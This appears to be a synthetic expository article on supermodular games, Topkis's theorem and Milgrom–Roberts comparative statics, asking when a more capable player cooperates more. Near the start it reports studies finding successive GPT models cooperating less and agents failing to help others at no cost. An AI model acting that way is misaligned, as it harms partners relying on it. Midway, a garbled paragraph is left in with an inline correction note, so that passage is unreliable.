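# Supermodular games and the conditions under which a more capable player prefers cooperation

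## Cooperation and capability as ordered quantities

A supermodular game is one in which each player has more reason to do more of something when the others do more of it. Bank runs can be supermodular games, since depositors have more reason to withdraw as others withdraw. So can arms races, the spread of communication networks and some kinds of price competition. If a player decides several things at once, those decisions must also reinforce one another. The theory is mostly used to predict the direction of changes, by identifying when an increase in some feature of the situation raises a player's best choice and the outcome of the whole game. This often doesn't require exact figures for what anyone stands to gain.

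Let the choice be how much to cooperate and the feature be how capable one player is. The theory then bears on whether a player cooperates more when it becomes more capable but its goals stay the same. The answer isn't obvious. A more capable player may get more out of joint work, which is a reason to put more in, but it may also manage well enough alone or be better at taking advantage of others.

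Researchers have started asking this about AI agents. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports mean cooperation rates across ten cooperation games of 50.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, 38.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 per cent for the later GPT-5 Mini. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines agents that fail to help one another even when they would lose nothing by helping. Successive models differ in training as well as ability, so the decline across these GPT models isn't enough to show that greater capability caused it.

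### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents everything the player cares about, including any reluctance to break a promise or desire for its partner to do well. For two players i and j, a_i and a_j are their actions and u_i is player i's payoff.

A player's best reply is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best reply to the rest, so nobody gains by changing alone. *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities* (Echenique, 2001) gives an example in which two players each pick α or β. If both pick α they get 2 each, if both pick β they get 1 each, and if they differ they get nothing. Each player's best reply is to match the other,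 so (α, α) and (β, β) are both equilibria. Both players earn less at (β, β) than at (α, α), but neither can fix this alone, because a player who switches to α while the other stays at β drops from 1 to 0.

Some games have no equilibrium in unrandomised choices. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so the loser always wants to turn their coin over.

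Capability enters as a number θ_i in player i's payoff, higher for a more capable player. This may look like a change of goals, since the payoffs are where the goals are. But what an action achieves depends on the skill of whoever takes it. A baker who wants to sell as much bread as possible wants the same thing after learning to work faster; an extra hour at the oven simply brings in more. "Goals unchanged" therefore means that the formula for the payoff stays as it is and only θ_i moves. If the player came to enjoy beating its partner, the formula itself would change, and its new behaviour would be no evidence about capability. (One can also model capability as a larger set of possible actions, which needs separate treatment.)

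### Why the order comes first

We can call one action more cooperative than another only if the actions are ordered. In Echenique's game, α and β are only labels, so nothing makes α higher than β. When the action is a single level of effort, from 0 for none to 1 for full cooperation, the actions are ordered as numbers. The theory uses only this order. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) point out in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* that relabelling actions in a way that keeps their order does not affect supermodularity. A level of 0.4 is therefore more cooperation than 0.2, but "twice as much" has no meaning of its own.

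Cooperation is harder to rank when it has several parts. One partner may share data freely and do little of the work, while another does the reverse. The usual order ranks one partner's cooperation above another's only if it is at least as high in every part, so it leaves these two unranked. Capability has the same problem. An agent that now plans better but remembers worse is neither more nor less capable in this sense, so a theorem about rising capability does not apply to it.

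Whether the theory applies can depend on what one counts. Milgrom and Roberts model an arms race over many periods and find that the game is supermodular if countries' plans are ordered by the stock of arms held in each period, but not if they are ordered by each period's investment. Suppose a tenth of all weapons wear out each year. A country that buys 10 units in the first year and none in the second holds 10 and then 9. If it buys 5 and then 3, it holds 5 and then 7.5. The first plan is higher in both years when ordered by stock, but the plans can't be ranked by purchases, because 10 is more than 5 and 0 is less than 3. Ordering plans by help given to date could likewise give a different result from ordering them by help given each month.

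The arms race is a game of strategic complements, because more arms on one side make more arms worthwhile on the other, but the result is not cooperation. Complementarity makes players raise or lower their actions together, and whether that is good depends on what the actions are.

One can also reverse a player's order. When two firms each choose how much to produce, a larger output by one typically makes the other want to produce less, so their outputs are strategic substitutes. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, describe the standard trick of reversing the order on the second firm's output, so that producing less counts as "higher". The game then becomes supermodular, and all the usual results apply. The trick depends on there being two players. Yildiz (2024), in *Supermodular Games*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, notes that the standard linear model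 with more than two firms cannot be made supermodular. The reversal is mathematically valid, but it changes what the results mean for cooperation. If "higher" means more cooperation for one player and less for the other, a theorem that both actions go up implies that one player cooperates more and the other less.

In Echenique's view, the modeller is completely free to choose the order, because it is a tool for analysis and never part of the description of a game. He proves that any game with two or more equilibria has some order under which best replies rise together. Putting one equilibrium at the bottom and another at the top is enough. Vives and Vravosinos conclude that the theory covers a fairly narrow class of games if the order has to be a natural one, and that it covers most games but is of little use if the modeller may build the order after finding the equilibria.

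Echenique's result seems to imply that assuming strategic complementarities rules out little when modellers can order the strategies however they like, so it is sensible to fix the order before solving the game.

[Correction: delete the one-sentence paragraph directly above, which came out garbled. The section continues from here.]

Echenique's proof is a good reason to fix the order before solving the game. If "higher" is defined in advance to mean more cooperative for every player, then whether a game is supermodular depends on the game itself, and it may not be. Adding a parameter such as capability also limits the modeller's freedom to choose an order. Echenique shows that for some families of games, the parameter's effect can't be derived from the theory under any order.

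### A joint project

A small example, constructed for illustration, makes this concrete. Two players work on a joint project. Each picks a cooperation level from 0 to 1, and player i's payoff is

u_i = θ_i a_i(0.2 + 0.5 a_j) − a_i²/2.

The bracketed term is the return on a unit of i's cooperation per unit of capability. It is 0.2 if the partner does nothing and rises to 0.7 if the partner cooperates fully. Capability θ_i multiplies that return. The last term is the amount i's effort subtracts from the payoff, and it grows faster than the effort does. The first half of full effort subtracts 0.125 and the second half another 0.375. Player j's payoff has the same form with the roles swapped, and θ_j may differ from θ_i. The coefficients are not based on data.

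With θ_i = 1, player i's payoffs at a few levels are:

| | Partner at 0 | Partner at 0.5 | Partner at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player i at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player i at 0.5 | −0.025 | 0.1 | 0.225 |
| Player i at 1 | −0.3 | −0.05 | 0.2 |

Whenever player i contributes something, its payoff rises with its partner's cooperation, a property economists call positive spillovers. A player who contributes nothing gets nothing, so neither player can free-ride. This assumption favors cooperation, since in many cooperation problems the defector gets the highest payoff. The example also favors cooperation by assuming that capability's only effect is to make a player's own cooperation more productive.

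Yildiz uses a payoff of the same form to model people searching for trading partners, where θ is the value of a match and the chance of a match depends on one's own effort and the average effort of others. In Milgrom and Roberts's version, searching is pointless if nobody else searches, so there is an equilibrium in which nobody does. The 0.2 in the joint project rules this out, because a little effort is worthwhile even if the partner makes none.

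### Three meanings of "prefers cooperation"

A player may *choose more cooperation than before*, meaning that its best choice is higher at its new level of capability than at its old one. Suppose the partner contributes nothing and player i's capability θ_i rises from 1 to 2. Player i's best choice then rises from 0.2 to 0.4, but full cooperation would still give it a payoff of −0.1, compared with 0 for contributing nothing.

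A player may *find cooperation better than defection, given its beliefs about the partner*. This compares two actions at a fixed capability. If the only available levels are 0 and 1, a player with θ_i = 1 gains from cooperating when it expects the partner's level to average more than 0.6. With θ_i = 2, the expected average only has to exceed 0.1. A more capable player therefore cooperates at a lower expectation, but it still defects if it expects the partner's level to be 0.

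Finally, a player may *earn more in the cooperative outcome than outside it*. This compares whole outcomes, so it can hold even when cooperating is a bad choice. In Echenique's game, both players earn more when both choose α, but a player who believes the partner has less than a one-in-three chance of choosing α does better by choosing β.

A rise in capability can also increase how much a player would cooperate within a joint project while making it prefer to leave. Suppose player i could work alone instead, for a payoff of 0.1 when θ_i = 1 and 1.0 when θ_i = 2. With a fully cooperative partner, the rise in θ_i moves player i's best choice within the project from 0.7 to 1, and its payoff there from 0.245 to 0.9. Player i now prefers to leave because 0.9 is less than the 1.0 it would get from working alone.

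Milgrom and Roberts treat players' choices and their payoffs in separate theorems. One gives conditions under which the highest and lowest equilibria rise with a parameter. Another ranks the equilibria by each player's payoff, which requires a condition beyond the definition of a supermodular game. If every player gains when the others take higher actions (positive spillovers), the largest equilibrium is the best one for all of them. If some players gain and the rest lose, it is the best equilibrium for the first group and the worst for the second. Even with positive spillovers for everyone, the theorem compares only equilibria of the same game, so it leaves open whether a player would do better outside that game.

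### Where the theory comes from

The theory began with problems facing a single decision-maker. Donald Topkis's *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice* (1978) gave general conditions under which the best solutions to such a problem rise with a parameter. (The negative of a submodular function is supermodular, so minimising the one is maximising the other.) In 1979 Topkis extended the idea to games, proved that equilibria exist, with a largest and a smallest among them, and gave a procedure for finding those two. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer's *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985) introduced the terms "strategic complements" and "strategic substitutes" for cases where more aggressive play by one firm respectively raises or lowers its rivals' marginal profitability. Vives's *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities* (1990) analysed the existence and order structure of equilibria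 without the usual assumption that payoffs are quasiconcave (for a single action, roughly that they have one peak). In the same year, Milgrom and Roberts showed that the theory covers many economic applications and that players who learn by a wide range of methods end up between the smallest and largest equilibria. Their theorem on earnings extended one that Cooper and John had proved in 1988 for coordination failures in macroeconomics.

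## When one player's best choice rises with capability

Suppose player i takes its partner's cooperation level as given. Whether player i cooperates more after becoming more capable depends on what capability does to the gain from cooperating more. Pick any two cooperation levels and work out how much player i's payoff changes when it moves from the lower to the higher. If that change is always at least as large for a more capable player, the payoff has *increasing differences* in a_i and θ_i. In symbols, for any levels a′ < a″ and any capabilities θ′ < θ″,

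u_i(a″, θ″) − u_i(a′, θ″) ≥ u_i(a″, θ′) − u_i(a′, θ′),

with the partner's level a_j the same throughout. The gain doesn't have to be positive, and capability may make the player better or worse off overall.

For a smooth payoff there is a quick test. The derivative ∂u_i/∂a_i is the gain from a little more cooperation, so increasing differences holds if that gain never falls as capability rises:

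∂²u_i/∂a_i∂θ_i ≥ 0 at every a_i and θ_i.

In the joint project, u_i = θ_i a_i(0.2 + 0.5a_j) − a_i²/2, so this second derivative is 0.2 + 0.5a_j, which is positive whatever the partner does.

If the partner's level is 0.4, the bracket is 0.4 and the payoff is 0.4θ_i a_i − a_i²/2. More cooperation raises the payoff as long as its marginal return, 0.4θ_i, exceeds its marginal cost, a_i. The best choice is therefore 0.4θ_i, until it reaches the maximum of 1 at θ_i = 2.5. When θ_i rises from 1 to 1.5, the best choice rises from 0.4 to 0.6, because moving from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the payoff from 0.08 to 0.06 when θ_i = 1 but raises it from 0.16 to 0.18 when θ_i = 1.5.

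### Topkis's theorem

Suppose a player's payoff has increasing differences in a single action a_i and capability θ_i, and the same action levels are available at two capabilities. Then, by Topkis's theorem, the player's best choice at the higher capability is at least as high as at the lower one, except possibly when several choices tie for best.

To prove it, let x be a best choice at the lower capability θ′ and y a best choice at the higher capability θ″. If y is at least as high as x, there is nothing to prove, so suppose y is lower than x.

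- Since x is best at θ′, moving from y up to x doesn't lower the payoff there: u_i(x, θ′) − u_i(y, θ′) ≥ 0.
- By increasing differences, the same move gains at least as much at θ″, so u_i(x, θ″) − u_i(y, θ″) ≥ 0 as well.
- Since y is best at θ″, the move can't raise the payoff there: u_i(x, θ″) − u_i(y, θ″) ≤ 0.

All these differences must therefore be zero, so the player is indifferent between x and y at both capabilities. The choice can fall as capability rises only if there is such a tie. If the gains rise strictly with capability, the choice cannot fall at all, because the difference at θ″ would have to be both above zero and no more than zero.

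The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the payoff, so Topkis's theorem also covers payoffs with jumps and several peaks. The usual method in economics, which differentiates the condition for an optimum, requires a smooth payoff and a best choice away from the ends of the range. In the joint project, the effort term −a_i²/2 doesn't contain θ_i, so it cancels when one compares gains across capabilities. Any other cost that doesn't depend on capability would cancel too.

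Suppose, for example, that cooperating at all takes some preparation, which subtracts 0.1 from the payoff at every level above 0. With the partner at 0.4, the best positive level is still 0.4θ_i, but it gives a payoff of 0.08θ_i² − 0.1. At θ_i = 1 that is −0.02, so the player doesn't cooperate. It begins to cooperate at a capability of about 1.12, where its choice jumps from 0 to about 0.45. A small improvement in capability therefore has no effect below this threshold but a large effect if it crosses it.

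At the jump, the player is indifferent between 0 and 0.45, so it has two best choices. A full statement of the theorem must therefore define what it means for a set of best choices to rise. The theorem also needs this definition when cooperation has several parts.

### Several kinds of cooperation at once

Let player i choose three things: effort, disclosure (how much of what it knows it shares) and restraint (how far it refrains from taking advantage of its partner). Under the usual part-by-part order, some of these plans can't be ranked against each other, but they can still be combined. The *join* of two plans takes the higher level of each part, and the *meet* takes the lower. For the plans (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.9, 0.5), the join is (0.8, 0.9, 0.5) and the meet is (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). A set of plans ordered in this way is a *lattice* if it contains the join and the meet of every two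 of its members. (In general, the join is the lowest element that is at least as high as both, and the meet is the highest element that is no higher than either.)

A limited budget can prevent the available plans from forming a lattice. If effort and disclosure together can't exceed 1, a player may choose (1, 0) or (0, 1) but not their join, (1, 1). Suppose a player has one free hour, and an hour of effort is worth θ_i while an hour of disclosure is worth 1.2. When its capability rises from θ_i = 1 to θ_i = 1.5, the player switches the hour from disclosure to effort, even though disclosure is worth as much as before. Yildiz (2010), in *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games*, regards such constraints as a substantial limit on the theory. Reversing the order on one activity solves the problem for two activities, as it did for two firms, but not for three or more that share a budget.

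The payoff needs a condition as well. A function f is *supermodular* if, for any two plans x and y,

f(join of x and y) + f(meet of x and y) ≥ f(x) + f(y).

When effort and disclosure are each either 0 or 1, this means that the gain from doing both is at least the sum of the gains from doing each alone. For smooth payoffs, as Vives and Vravosinos set out, the payoff's cross-derivative must be at least zero for every pair of the player's own actions. Effort, disclosure and restraint make three such pairs, and capability must also have increasing differences with each of the three actions, so there are six conditions. The one-dimensional theorem needed no condition on pairs of own actions because it had only one action.

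A set of best choices B is at least as high as another set A in the *strong set order* if, for every plan a in A and b in B, the join of a and b is in B and their meet is in A. On a single scale, {0.5, 1} is at least as high as {0, 0.5}. The sets {0, 1} and {0.5} are unranked, because a player whose best choices change from one to the other could move either up or down.

The general theorem, from *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice*, can now cover all three actions. If the available plans form a lattice, and the payoff is supermodular in the player's own actions and has increasing differences between each action and capability, then the set of best plans rises with capability in the strong set order. The proof in Yildiz's lecture slides, *Supermodularity*, resembles the one above. Let x be a best plan at high capability and y a best plan at low capability. Their join can't have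 a higher payoff than x at high capability, and their meet can't have a higher payoff than y at low capability. But under the theorem's conditions, the join's payoff at high capability plus the meet's at low capability is at least x's payoff at high capability plus y's at low capability. So the join is also a best plan at high capability and the meet is also a best plan at low capability, as the strong set order requires.

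Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”*, describe two effects behind the result. Capability affects each action directly, with the other actions held fixed, and indirectly, because the actions then influence one another. Increasing differences makes the direct effect positive, and supermodularity makes the indirect effect reinforce it.

If one pair of actions are substitutes, the indirect effect can outweigh the direct one. Suppose that once player i discloses its data, its partner can do the work, and any effort by player i mostly duplicates it. The payoffs, again constructed for illustration, are:

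| | Low capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Effort only | 1 | 4 |
| Disclosure only | 2 | 3 |
| Both | −1 | 3 |

Capability increases the gain from effort by 3 and the gain from disclosure by 1, whether or not the player also takes the other action. Although each action becomes more attractive on its own, the best plan changes from disclosure only to effort only. This happens because capability increases the gain from effort more, and disclosure is no longer worthwhile once the player exerts effort.

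A pair of substitutes can also reduce cooperation in actions outside the pair. Suppose restraint adds 0.5 to the payoff if the player discloses and subtracts 0.5 if it doesn't, regardless of its effort or capability. Restraint and disclosure are then complements, and restraint and effort don't affect each other. At low capability the player discloses and shows restraint, for a payoff of 2.5. At high capability it works but neither discloses nor shows restraint, for a payoff of 4, so two of the three forms of cooperation have fallen.

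The theorem still doesn't apply if we reverse the order on disclosure and restraint. All three actions would then be complements, but because capability raises the return to disclosure, it would lower the return to nondisclosure. If capability had no direct effect on disclosure, the theorem would apply after the reversal and predict that effort rises with capability while disclosure and restraint fall.

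### When only the ranking of payoffs matters

Increasing differences is stricter than necessary for a player's best choice to rise with capability. Suppose a player's payoffs from defecting (a_i = 0) and cooperating (a_i = 1) are 1 and 2 at low capability, and 3 and 5 at high capability. The gain from cooperating rises from 1 to 2, so the payoffs have increasing differences. If we use the logarithms of these payoffs instead, the gain falls from about 0.69 to about 0.51, and increasing differences fails. But the player still cooperates at both capabilities, because taking logarithms doesn't change which payoff is larger.

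Supermodularity in a player's own actions has the same weakness. In an example from Yildiz's lecture notes, doing neither of two actions is worth 0, doing only one is worth 1, and doing both is worth 3. The payoff is supermodular because 3 + 0 exceeds 1 + 1. If we take the square root of each payoff, doing both is still the best plan, but the payoff is no longer supermodular because √3 is less than 2.

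Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, replaced both conditions with ones that depend only on how the player ranks its options. *Single crossing* replaces increasing differences. It requires that if a higher action is at least as good as a lower one at low capability, it remains so at high capability, and if it is strictly better, it remains strictly better. The name comes from the graph of the gain from choosing the higher action, plotted against capability. Quah and Strulovici (2012), in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, describe this curve as crossing the horizontal axis just once, from negative to positive. It can rise and fall any number of times on either side of the crossing.

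*Quasisupermodularity*, which replaces supermodularity, requires that if moving from the meet of x and y up to x raises the payoff, then moving from y up to their join raises it too. This must again hold in both a weak and a strict form. If effort raises the payoff without disclosure, for example, it must also do so with disclosure, and the same must hold with the two swapped. The table above violates this condition because, at low capability, effort raises the payoff by 1 without disclosure but lowers it by 3 with disclosure. Milder substitutes can satisfy it. If effort alone were worth 3, disclosure alone 2 and both 4, each would add less alongside the other but would still be worth doing.

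A player's payoff is therefore suitable if some increasing transformation of it meets the stricter conditions. Yildiz uses this for a bidder in an auction, whose expected payoff is the value of winning at a given bid multiplied by the chance of winning. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and if the chance of winning depends only on the bid, its term cancels when one compares types of bidder. One can then show that some types bid more than others without knowing the chance of winning. The same method would work for a player whose payoff is the value of a project multiplied by the chance that its partner stays. If that chance depends on the player's cooperation and not on its capability, only the logarithm of the project's value needs increasing differences. The method would not work if partners were more likely to stay with a capable player, because the term would no longer cancel.

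Milgrom and Shannon's conditions are sufficient, and they are also necessary in a particular sense. Amir and Rietzke restate the theorem in three parts:

- If the payoff is quasisupermodular at both capabilities and single crossing holds between them, the best choices rise with capability in the strong set order. They also do so if the set of available actions rises at the same time.
- At a fixed capability, the best choices rise with *every* rise in the set of available actions exactly when the payoff is quasisupermodular.
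- If the best choices rise with capability for *every* set of available actions, single crossing must hold.

For a given set of actions, a player's best choice can rise with capability even though single crossing fails. Suppose cooperation levels 0, 0.5 and 1 pay 0, 2 and 1 at low capability, and 2, 1 and 3 at high capability. The best choice rises from 0.5 to 1. But 0.5 pays more than 0 at low capability and less at high capability, which violates single crossing. If full cooperation became unavailable, perhaps because the partner could not use that much help, the best choice would fall from 0.5 to 0. A weaker condition than single crossing may therefore be enough when the available actions are known exactly, but a prediction that must hold whichever actions are removed requires single crossing in full.

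Several weaker conditions lie between these cases. Vives and Vravosinos mention the interval dominance order, which Quah and Strulovici introduced in 2009. It compares a higher action with a lower one only when, at low capability, the higher action is at least as good as everything in between. This is enough for the best choice to rise with capability as long as the available actions form an unbroken range.

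Comparing only two capabilities also requires weaker assumptions. Amir and Rietzke show that the payoff needn't be quasisupermodular at either capability, as long as some quasisupermodular payoff function lies between the two payoffs. This means that single crossing holds from the low-capability payoff to this function and from this function to the high-capability payoff. The function can be one of the two original payoffs. In the table, suppose that doing both were worth 7 at high capability instead of 3, because a very capable player could work without duplicating what its partner does. At low capability, effort and disclosure would still each reduce the gain from the other. But the high-capability payoff would now be supermodular, so their result applies and the best plan rises from disclosure alone to both effort and disclosure. This is useful for studying a single improvement in capability,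 since one needn't know the payoffs at the capabilities in between.

Vives and Vravosinos note two practical drawbacks of the ordinal conditions. The conditions have no test in terms of derivatives, and adding two payoffs that satisfy them can produce one that doesn't. Quah and Strulovici's simplest counterexample adds the constant −2 to the function sin(s) + 2. If sin(θ_i) + 2 is the gain from cooperating, it stays between 1 and 3 as capability rises, so it is always positive and satisfies single crossing. If cooperating also lowers the payoff by a constant 2, the net gain is sin(θ_i), which changes sign repeatedly and violates single crossing. Such a constant would not affect whether increasing differences holds.

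### Uncertainty about the partner

A player who doesn't know what its partner will do has to average its payoffs over the possibilities, which involves adding them. Quah and Strulovici show that, as a result, a player's choice may rise with a parameter in every situation when the player knows which one it is in, but fall when the player is unsure.

The figures 1, 2, 3 and 5 can illustrate this if they are earnings. Suppose the player's payoff is the logarithm of its earnings, which makes it risk-averse. Cooperation is profitable with a reliable partner but unprofitable with an exploitative one, against which capability does not help.

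| | Earnings from defecting | Earnings from cooperating | Change in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable partner, low capability | 1 | 2 | +0.69 |
| Reliable partner, high capability | 3 | 5 | +0.51 |
| Exploitative partner, either capability | 1 | 0.55 | −0.60 |

If the player knows which kind of partner it has, capability doesn't affect its choice. It cooperates with the reliable partner and defects against the exploitative one, so single crossing holds in both cases. If it thinks the two are equally likely, cooperating raises its expected payoff by about 0.05 at low capability but lowers it by about 0.04 at high capability, so the more capable player defects. It defects even though cooperating adds more to its expected *earnings* at high capability (0.775) than at low capability (0.275). The more capable player already does well with a reliable partner even if it defects, so the extra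 earnings matter less to it, while its possible loss matters as much as before.

Quah and Strulovici's condition for avoiding this is *signed-ratio monotonicity*. It requires that, wherever one of two gains is positive and the other negative, the size of the loss divided by the size of the gain does not rise with the parameter. Here the ratio rises from 0.86 to 1.17, so the condition fails. The ratio is also the minimum odds of a reliable partner at which cooperating is worthwhile. At low capability the player cooperates if it thinks the chance of a reliable partner is at least 46 per cent, and at high capability it needs 54 per cent. Players whose estimates lie between those figures stop cooperating when they become more capable.

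Quah and Strulovici prove that if two functions each satisfy single crossing, every weighted average of them also satisfies it exactly when signed-ratio monotonicity holds. With many possible kinds of partner, this condition must hold for every pair of kinds. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing*, show that the condition is closely linked to the standard definition of one person being less risk-averse than another.

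A risk-averse player's best choice can still rise with capability. Quah and Strulovici study a firm that must choose its output before it knows how strong demand will be, and they find conditions under which lower costs still lead it to produce more. One is that the firm minds a given risk less when it is richer, which is also true of a player with logarithmic payoffs. But lower costs help the firm at every level of demand, whereas capability in the example above helps only with a reliable partner. Suppose capability also added 2 to the player's earnings with an exploitative partner, so that it earned 3 by defecting and 2.55 by cooperating. Losing 0.45 would then lower its payoff by only 0.16, and the more capable player would cooperate.

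None of this arises if the payoffs, rather than the earnings behind them, have increasing differences for every kind of partner, because an average of gains that don't fall with capability doesn't fall either. The joint project is such a case, so the theorem applies there whatever a player believes about its partner's level, provided those beliefs don't change with the player's own capability. If they do, assumptions about the beliefs are needed as well. *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty* (1998) examines how stronger assumptions about payoffs allow weaker ones about probabilities, and vice versa.

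### Rising gains that never become positive

These conditions concern how the gain from cooperating changes, or whether its sign can change back, but none of them ensures that a player ever cooperates. Suppose again that the player can only cooperate or defect, and that cooperation's advantage over defection is −1/θ_i. This advantage rises with capability, from −1 at θ_i = 1 to −0.01 at θ_i = 100, so increasing differences holds and Topkis's theorem implies that the player's choice won't fall. But the advantage is always negative, so the player defects at every level of capability.

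Every player may also cooperate at all levels of capability even though increasing differences fails. If the advantage of cooperating is 1/θ_i, for example, it shrinks as capability θ_i rises but stays positive, so cooperating is always the best action. The slope of the advantage shows only how capability changes the incentive to cooperate. The advantage might shrink this way if capability also raised what the player could earn without cooperating.

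Showing that a sufficiently capable player cooperates requires finding a capability at which cooperating is at least as good as defecting. Single crossing then ensures that cooperating remains at least as good at every higher capability. Adding a constant benefit of 0.2 to the first example makes the advantage of cooperating 0.2 − 1/θ_i, which reaches zero at θ_i = 5. With a benefit of 0.01, it reaches zero only at θ_i = 100. At every capability, the advantage rises at the same rate in both cases, so observing that rise doesn't reveal how capable players would have to be before they chose to cooperate.

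## From one player's choice to equilibrium

The results so far take the partner's cooperation level as given. But if player 1 becomes more capable and cooperates more, player 2 may want to change its own level, which in turn changes what is best for player 1. So whether greater capability leads to more cooperation in equilibrium depends on how it affects each player's gains and how the players respond to each other.

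### What makes a game supermodular

Milgrom and Roberts call a game supermodular if it meets four conditions for every player:

- The player's available actions form a *complete lattice*, which means that every set of them, including infinite sets, has a join and a meet among the available actions. The levels from 0 to 1 qualify. Without the endpoints they wouldn't, because there would be no highest level.
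- The payoff has an upper limit and is continuous enough for a best reply to exist.
- The payoff is supermodular in the player's own actions. This holds automatically if the player has only one action.
- The payoff has increasing differences in the player's own actions and the others' actions, so cooperating more gains at least as much when the others cooperate more.

For smooth payoffs, the last condition requires ∂²u_i/∂a_i∂a_j ≥ 0. In the joint project, where u_i = θ_i a_i(0.2 + 0.5a_j) − a_i²/2, this derivative is 0.5θ_i, so the game is supermodular whenever both players' capabilities θ_i are positive.

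The definition of a supermodular game doesn't cover changes in a player's capability. Those require the separate condition from the one-player theory, increasing differences in a_i and θ_i. If θ_i divided the return on cooperation instead of multiplying it, the joint project would still be supermodular at each capability, but players would cooperate less as they became more capable.

### The largest and smallest equilibrium

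Topkis's theorem applies to any parameter of a player's payoff, and the partner's level is such a parameter. In a supermodular game, a player's best reply therefore rises with its partner's level, or at least doesn't fall. (If several replies tie for best, the highest and the lowest of them both rise.)

Let B map each pair of levels to the pair of best replies to them. In the joint project with θ_1 = θ_2 = 1, B(a_1, a_2) = (0.2 + 0.5a_2, 0.2 + 0.5a_1). An equilibrium is a fixed point of B, meaning a pair that B leaves unchanged. By Tarski's fixed-point theorem, if a map f on a complete lattice is order-preserving, so that x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y), then it has a largest and a smallest fixed point.

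The proof for the largest equilibrium starts with all the pairs x that satisfy B(x) ≥ x. At least one such pair exists, since B can't lower the lowest pair. Let e be the join of all these pairs.

- Each such x is no higher than e, so x ≤ B(x) ≤ B(e). This makes B(e) at least as high as every one of these pairs, and hence at least as high as their join, e.
- Applying B to both sides of B(e) ≥ e gives B(B(e)) ≥ B(e). So B(e) is itself one of the pairs that B doesn't lower, and it can't be higher than e.
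- Therefore B(e) = e. Any other fixed point also satisfies B(x) ≥ x, so e is the largest.

Reversing the inequalities gives the smallest fixed point. When a player has several best replies, applying the argument to the highest ones gives the largest equilibrium, and applying it to the lowest gives the smallest. Unlike matching pennies, a supermodular game therefore always has an equilibrium in which no player randomises.

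In the joint project, both equilibria can be found by repeatedly replacing each player's level with its best reply, starting once from full cooperation and once from none:

| Round | Both levels, starting at 1 | Both levels, starting at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 0.375 |
| Limit | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two sequences meet, so (0.4, 0.4) is the only equilibrium. Each player's payoff there is 0.08.

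The table also shows how players might reason their way to the equilibrium. No level above 0.7 or below 0.2 is a best reply to anything the partner could do. A player who knows that its partner will avoid those levels can then rule out levels above 0.55 or below 0.3, and so on. Milgrom and Roberts prove that in any supermodular game, the actions that survive this repeated elimination all lie between the smallest and largest equilibria. If the two coincide, players can reach the equilibrium without first assuming that they are in it.

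Randomising doesn't widen the range of equilibria if each player chooses the level of a single action. *Mixed equilibria in games of strategic complementarities* (Echenique, 2003) shows that the largest and smallest equilibria still involve no randomising. Echenique ranks one randomised action above another if its chance of reaching any given level is at least as high. The extension to randomised actions fails when actions have several parts.

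### When one player becomes more capable

The same proof shows how the equilibria change when capability rises. Suppose each player's payoff has increasing differences in its own action and θ_1. Raising θ_1 then raises best replies, so B still doesn't lower any pair it didn't lower before, and there may be more such pairs. The join of a larger set is at least as high, so the largest equilibrium can't fall. The mirror-image argument shows that the smallest equilibrium can't fall either. This is Milgrom and Roberts's theorem on how equilibria change with a parameter.

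In the joint project, only player 1's payoff contains θ_1. Player 2's gains therefore satisfy the condition with equality, and only player 1's payoff needs checking. Player 2 still cooperates more in the new equilibrium because player 1 does.

When θ_1 rises from 1 to 1.5 and θ_2 stays at 1, the best replies become

a_1 = 1.5(0.2 + 0.5a_2) = 0.3 + 0.75a_2 and a_2 = 0.2 + 0.5a_1.

Substituting the second into the first gives a_1 = 0.45 + 0.375a_1, so a_1 = 0.72 and a_2 = 0.56. The equilibrium moves from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.72, 0.56), and the payoffs move from (0.08, 0.08) to (0.2592, 0.1568).

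If player 2 had stayed at 0.4, player 1 would have moved only to 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. This is the direct effect of capability, which the one-player theorem covers. The rest of the change comes from feedback: player 2's best reply to 0.6 is 0.5, player 1's best reply to 0.5 is 0.675, and player 2's best reply to that is 0.5375. Each round adds 0.375 times as much to player 1's level as the round before, so the direct increase of 0.2 grows to 0.2/(1 − 0.375) = 0.32. Feedback accounts for 0.12 of that increase and for all of player 2's.

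The factor 0.375 is the product of the slopes of the two players' best replies, 0.75 and 0.5. If player 2's best reply didn't depend on player 1's level, there would be no feedback and player 1 would stop at 0.6.

This calculation assumes that player 2 either knows how capable player 1 has become or learns to respond to its new behaviour. The theory can still apply when player 2 is uncertain about player 1's capability. Milgrom and Roberts cite a result by Vives that adding private information about payoff parameters to a family of supermodular games yields another supermodular game. Their examples include a search model in which players are unsure of one another's search costs.

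### Who gains from the change

More cooperation in equilibrium doesn't by itself mean that the more capable player is better off. For that, two further assumptions are sufficient: player i's payoff doesn't fall when its own capability rises and all actions stay the same, and spillovers are positive. Let (a_i′, a_j′) be the largest equilibrium at capability θ′, and (a_i″, a_j″) the largest at a higher capability θ″. Then

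u_i(a_i″, a_j″, θ″) ≥ u_i(a_i′, a_j″, θ″) ≥ u_i(a_i′, a_j′, θ″) ≥ u_i(a_i′, a_j′, θ′).

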